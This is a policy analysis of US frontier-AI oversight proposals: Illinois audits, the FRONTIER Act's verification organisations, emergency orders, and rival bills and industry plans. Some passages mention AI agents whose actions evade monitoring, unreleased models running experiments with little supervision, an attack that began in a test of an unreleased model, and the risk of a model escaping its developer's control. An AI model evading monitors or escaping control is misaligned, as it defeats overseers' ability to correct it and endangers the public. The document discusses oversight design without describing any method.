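The main objection to the law is that nobody knows how to do the audit it requires. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, argued in testimony against the bill that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. It said developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk fines of up to $3 million. CCIA (2026), another trade association, asked the governor to veto the bill and first study whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply and whether the state should license them. Virginia has ordered a study of this kind.

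Some of these criticisms go too far. NetChoice complained that auditors would have to decide whether a risk of catastrophe was "unreasonable", but the law as enacted contains no such test. NetChoice also warned that compliance costs would hurt start-ups, which don't need an audit until their revenue passes $500 million.

Finding enough auditors may not be a serious problem either. If each of twelve developers needed an annual audit as large as METR's acceleration study at Anthropic, about seven full-time auditors could do the work. Even if auditing a whole framework took five times as long, Illinois would need only about 35 people. The Pentagon's cybersecurity programme, by contrast, would have needed assessors for more than 120,000 small contractors.

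Finding people with the right combination of skills is harder. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, note that large accounting firms know how to check a company against a stated set of controls but would have to add expertise in frontier models. AI evaluation groups have that expertise, but they mostly test models. Many also do research with the developers they would audit, which Malackowski and Malackowski believe the Act forbids.

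That reading may be too strict, because the Act bans financial interests, and some research partnerships involve no money. Illinois should clarify before 2028 whether auditors may accept help such as the free AI tokens that Anthropic gave METR, since an overly strict rule could exclude some of the most competent auditors.

Supporters reply that the law will create the auditing profession it needs. Developers and auditors have almost 18 months between the law's signing and the start of the audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects this period to encourage expertise and standards to develop, and considers the audits manageable because auditors only have to check compliance. Accounting firms could check whether a developer kept a specific promise without a new theory of AI safety.

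Malackowski and Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company and so could profit from the law, compare AI auditing with earlier professions. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. The Chicago Board of Trade had earlier introduced standard grades for grain, so buyers no longer had to inspect every wagon. After the 1929 stock market crash, federal securities laws helped build a profession of independent company auditors.

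Only the last example clearly supports the idea that a legal requirement can create a profession. The writers say that people first find a way to measure something, and a profession then forms around the measurement. Illinois has required the audits before anyone has agreed on how to measure compliance with a safety framework. If nobody sets a standard in time, each developer could choose the auditor whose method suits it best.

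Waiting for a study wouldn't necessarily solve this, because auditors learn by doing audits and developers have little reason to pay for one that nobody requires. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement begins. If several developers did this in 2027 and published the methods, Illinois could compare them and issue guidance before the first mandatory audits. Officials would learn most if two firms audited the same developer separately, since any disagreement would show which promises were too vague to check.

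## The FRONTIER Act and competing federal proposals

Auditors in Illinois will check whether a developer kept its promises, but not whether those promises were good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add the second check for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 in July 2026. Trahan has since reworked it, and other lawmakers, the White House and the AI companies have proposed rival plans.

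### Three tiers of developers

The July bill covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them into tiers by their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years. A company must meet both thresholds to enter a higher tier, and the duties of the lower tiers still apply to it.

| Tier | Three-year revenue | Three-year AI spending | Main duties |
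|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Follow a published safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

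Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, train equally capable models. Alder sells a popular chatbot. Over three years it has earned $30 billion and spent $25 billion on AI development, so it is in the top tier. Birch is a start-up that uses its model only for its own research. It has spent $12 billion of its investors' money and earned $40 million.

Birch's spending would put it in the top tier, but its revenue leaves it in the bottom one, so it needs no safety framework, auditor or IVO. It also doesn't have to publish a report on its model, because that duty begins when a company makes a model available to others. If Birch earns another $15 million, it has 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. But it won't need an IVO until its three-year revenue passes $5 billion, however much it spends.

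This gap is smaller than the one in Illinois, where a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue is exempt from the audit. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters calls the bill targeted. Its supporters say the thresholds spare smaller innovators. A spending test alone, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would also spare them and still cover Birch.

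The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. As training methods improve, a developer could use fewer than 10^26 operations to train a model as capable as those the Act covers. That developer would fall outside the Act unless Congress amended it.

### Compliance audits and internal use

The yearly audit for large developers closely follows the Illinois law, including its ban on paying auditors according to their findings. But the Commerce Department would also have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If these are specific enough, they could stop a developer from passing the audit by promising very little.

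The federal bill also explicitly gives auditors access to staff, and its fines could be larger. Each day of a violation counts separately, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million. The bill appears to contradict itself on redactions. One clause requires developers to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, but another gives officials access only to the redacted audit report.

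Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with Commerce, large developers must also send the department a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Alder might report, for example, that an unreleased model now runs experiments on its internal network with little supervision. Regulators would then know about such models before release, which matters because the Hugging Face attack involved experimental models. But developers write these summaries themselves, and Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research was more reassuring than its private one.

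### How an IVO would assess a developer

The bill draws on "regulatory markets," an idea described in 2019 by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In this model, the government sets a goal and licenses private regulators, which compete to find good ways of checking whether companies meet it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the model, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than lawmakers can.

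To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decides whether the plan is good enough.

Very large developers then choose an IVO from those with licences. The IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. Suppose Alder's IVO finds that the company's monitoring system misses some actions by its internal AI agents:

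- **Day 0:** The IVO sends its report to Commerce and Alder at the same time, with recommended fixes.
- **Day 14:** Alder tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do.
- **Day 21:** The IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
- **Day 30:** Alder sends Commerce its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

Simultaneous reporting is a large improvement on METR's reviews, in which Anthropic and OpenAI could remove findings before outsiders saw them. Alder can redact only the public version, and Commerce can overrule redactions that go too far. Commerce can also demand the supporting evidence, which Alder and the IVO must keep for five years. The bill doesn't stop the IVO from showing Alder a draft first, so the two could still negotiate before the official report.

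The bill is weaker on getting problems fixed. Alder can be fined for responding late or misleading Commerce, but the bill sets no penalty for refusing to make the recommended fixes. Commerce could require some corrective action through its regulations. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

Assessments would also take a long time to begin, because very large developers get a year to engage an IVO after Commerce licenses the first one that can take on the work. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and Commerce issued that licence a year later, Alder wouldn't need an IVO until March 2029.

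### When an IVO loses its licence

Commerce must revoke an IVO's licence if it finds any of the following:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading, or the IVO departed from it in a way that seriously weakened its work.
- The IVO is no longer independent of the AI industry.
- Its methods have become obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its obligations under the Act.
- Models it verified don't keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

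An IVO can keep its licence in the last case if it found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This gives the IVO a good reason to report weaknesses that its client would rather keep quiet. It may also encourage IVOs to list many minor concerns, since an IVO that warns about everything is less likely to be blamed.

The threat of losing the licence has to be the main discipline on IVOs, because the bill largely protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims can sue only over death or serious injury, and have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If criminals used a model to steal $5 billion, the victims couldn't sue the IVO that had approved it, even if the IVO had deliberately lied. Without some protection, a single disaster could bankrupt an IVO, and few organisations might want the job. But lawmakers could protect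 IVOs that make honest mistakes and still let victims sue over lies that cause financial losses.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO must judge whether a developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when it is mitigated enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose Alder's next model is expected to bring $40 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose a safeguard costing $1 billion would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1 percent. It would reduce the expected loss by $9 billion, so it is clearly worth buying, but the bill's definition doesn't require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

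The definition also has no upper limit on risk. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion could carry a nearly 20 percent chance of the same catastrophe and still pass. Alder and its customers might receive most of the benefits, while people who never use the model share the danger.

Some weighing of benefits is reasonable, since a rule that allowed no risk could keep a model that speeds up medical research off the market. Congress could keep the comparison but also set a maximum chance of catastrophe and require developers to adopt any safeguard whose benefits clearly exceed its cost. Even then, an IVO would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and a small change in that estimate could change the result.

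### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses a present or impending catastrophic risk. The bill sets the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the Illinois law. An IVO that discovers such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

In an urgent case, the Secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days without warning the company. The company can ask for a hearing, in which the government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. After that, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if the danger continues. The company can challenge a final order in court.

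A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to $10 million a day. Alder takes in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not stop it. But people who wilfully break an order can also go to prison for up to ten years, which is a much stronger deterrent for executives.

These powers cover Birch too, even though it has no IVO, but Commerce would have no regular outside reports on Birch and might not learn of the danger in time. Commerce could know that Alder's safeguards are inadequate and still be unable to use its emergency powers, because the harm isn't imminent. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms that these powers would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it makes the definition of "imminent" very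 important.

### Adding a tier for good conduct

Alder can't earn lighter treatment under the bill by behaving well. Scrutiny rises with size, and even a company with a perfect record needs an assessment every six months.

Congress could add a trusted status for very large developers. A company might qualify after three years in which it fixed every serious weakness its IVO found, reported incidents promptly and gave Commerce continuous access to selected logs. Deciding what the company should get in return would be harder. Trusted importers get faster clearance, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't make developers wait for approval, so Congress couldn't offer them the same benefit. The obvious reward would be fewer assessments, which would reduce scrutiny of the companies that could do the most damage.

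Faster decisions would be a more useful reward under the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff that requires approval before a model's release. If a new model would earn Alder $10 million a day, a decision 30 days sooner would be worth up to $300 million. The regulator could review a trusted company's application first without skipping any tests.

Three years would produce only six regular reports. If each had a 30 percent chance of finding a serious hidden weakness, a company with that weakness would still have about a 12 percent chance of a clean record. If each had a 10 percent chance, the figure would be 53 percent. The status would also make a favourable report more valuable, so companies would have more reason to pressure their IVO or keep quiet about incidents. Commerce could reduce that incentive by withdrawing the status when a company's reports are late or misleading, but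 not merely because it reported an incident.

### The White House's voluntary approach

In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft. Security agencies and NIST would build a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. The order rules out mandatory licensing, so the government can't use it to block a release.

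Officials would also help choose the trusted partners that get a model early. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government could use this power against companies it is in conflict with. Participation may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison of the current bills, says that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

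The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary too. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls, so they may choose their auditors before settling what the auditors should check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor.

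### A self-regulator for AI

Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have backed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A plan associated with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent includes a similar body. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and punishes violations. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

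If a single body did the audits, developers couldn't shop around for the most lenient auditor, as they could with competing IVOs. The body could also pay specialists well and compare every developer by the same method. But any danger its tests missed would go undetected at every company.

Funding would be a bigger problem for an AI body than it is for FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms and can upset any of them without risking much of its budget. If the six companies that signed the accord paid equal shares, each would provide about 17 percent of the AI body's budget. Congress could make the fees compulsory and let a government agency set them, so that no company could threaten to withhold its money.

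### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of a draft bill that Anthropic quietly gave lawmakers in the autumn. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

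In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Some of the same criticism applies to the July version of the FRONTIER Act, since its emergency powers also require imminent danger and exclude other federal action on those grounds.

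On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a much stricter outline. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe. This is closer to aircraft certification than the October draft is. Amodei also suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

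OpenAI called for binding rules earlier, in a strategy paper published in June and described in The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The strategy paper proposes independent audits, whistleblower protections, and mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that already tests models under voluntary agreements. Mandatory testing is useful even if officials can't block a model, because a company that releases one after a bad result can't claim ignorance. But it gives much less protection than it would if officials could block the release.

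### Liability protection or government standards

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who wrote with Ramakrishnan about regulating companies instead of models, has also proposed a form of private governance. Developers could choose to join a government-authorised private body, and those that met its standards would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would work much like trusted status.

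The benefit could be large enough for companies to participate voluntarily. A developer that expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $500 million a year would spend $50 million on safeguards to avoid them. But the threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to be careful. If the private body's standards were weak, the public would lose that protection and get little in return.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, takes the opposite approach. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. Developers would be liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep humans involved in AI research. Hashim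 and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that favours minimum safety standards. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. However, *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that any member of the public can report a serious incident to Commerce, though an employee who does so has no protection against being fired.

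| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who pays the testers | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Security agencies and NIST decide which models qualify | Government | Government | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Congress sets the goal and IVOs propose the methods | Licensed IVOs | The developer, presumably | Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
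| FINRA-style body | The body, under government oversight | The body | Industry | Depends on the powers Congress gives it |
| Anthropic's October draft | Congress defines the dangers | Registered evaluators | The developer may pay | Government, if one of three dangers is imminent |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Government evaluators | Government, unless it charges fees | Commerce |

The SAFE AI Act gives developers the least control over their own assessment, but it needs the most government experts. The FRONTIER Act would be easier to staff because IVOs could hire people at market salaries. A combination might work best, with IVOs doing most assessments and a small government team repeating some of them.

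### Do the largest developers write rules for themselves?

Critics suspect that AI companies support regulation to protect their business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. A Mozilla report from September estimated that models whose weights anyone can download were about four months behind the best closed American ones. Mandatory testing could slow these competitors or keep some out of the US market.

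A proposal can serve a company's interests and still be good policy, so it helps to look at who would bear the costs. The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties fall only on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, so it would be a poor way to crush start-ups. Anthropic's October draft deserves more suspicion of self-interest, because its narrow grounds for blocking a model would benefit Anthropic.

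### Can private bodies regulate?

American courts limit how much regulatory power Congress can give to private organisations. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body modelled on FINRA could face the same problem if it had the final say on whether a company can release a model.

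The FRONTIER Act is probably easier to defend in court. An IVO can criticise a developer and recommend fixes, but only the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model, and courts can review final orders. But if a court struck down the July version's verification system and left its limits on state laws in place, states couldn't enforce their own audit requirements and there would be no federal system to replace them. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws with a federal version that might not survive review.

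### Shopping for a lenient IVO

Suppose three licensed IVOs examine the model, which has expected benefits of $40 billion. They honestly estimate the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe at 1, 3 and 6 percent, so the expected losses are $10 billion, $30 billion and $60 billion. The model passes with the first two and fails with the third. Alder can hire either of the first two, and the third may lose business because it is cautious.

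Fathom responds that the government can revoke an IVO's licence if its work proves inadequate. But this threat will be weak if regulators wait for a disaster before using it, because even a lenient IVO could go many years without one.

The bill offers a better remedy, since Commerce can order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings. Commerce could choose some reports at random and have a second IVO repeat the work, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' pollution readings. Careless IVOs would then risk losing their licences even if no catastrophe had occurred. The bill bans payments that depend on findings only for compliance auditors, so Commerce should extend the ban to IVOs.

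Because there are only a handful of very large developers, each IVO may still depend heavily on one client. Under the bill, GAO would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. Congress could use those reports to decide whether Commerce should assign IVOs to developers instead of letting developers choose.

### Trahan's new version and the next Congress

The July bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The Institute for Law & AI said Congress shouldn't pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower limits on state laws and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the institute's Charlie Bullock called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted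 some flaws fixed.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting obligations on developers. Its limits on state laws would have taken effect immediately, but developers would have had a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, so there could have been a year with neither the state obligations nor the federal frameworks in force. The new version would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group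 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois could probably keep any part of its audit requirement that was stricter than the federal one.

Lau and colleagues cite Politico's report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he hasn't formally signed on to the new version. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act is now the only one of the three main bills with sponsors from both parties, and that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

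Technology companies have good reason to dislike this change, because a developer might have to meet federal rules and several different sets of state rules. CCIA, a trade association, wants Congress to prevent this. Its chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on his own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. The new version is clearly better for safety, because states could continue their own audits if a federal regulator turned out to be slow or short of staff.

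Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Ted Lieu, who will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he also wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems. But it covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

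Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special House panel on AI because they want to keep their authority over the subject, according to Lau and colleagues. President Trump could also veto a bill. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so to override a veto with every member voting, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

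Even if Congress agreed quickly, supervision might not start soon. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would give Commerce emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, nine months after the first Illinois audits are due to start.
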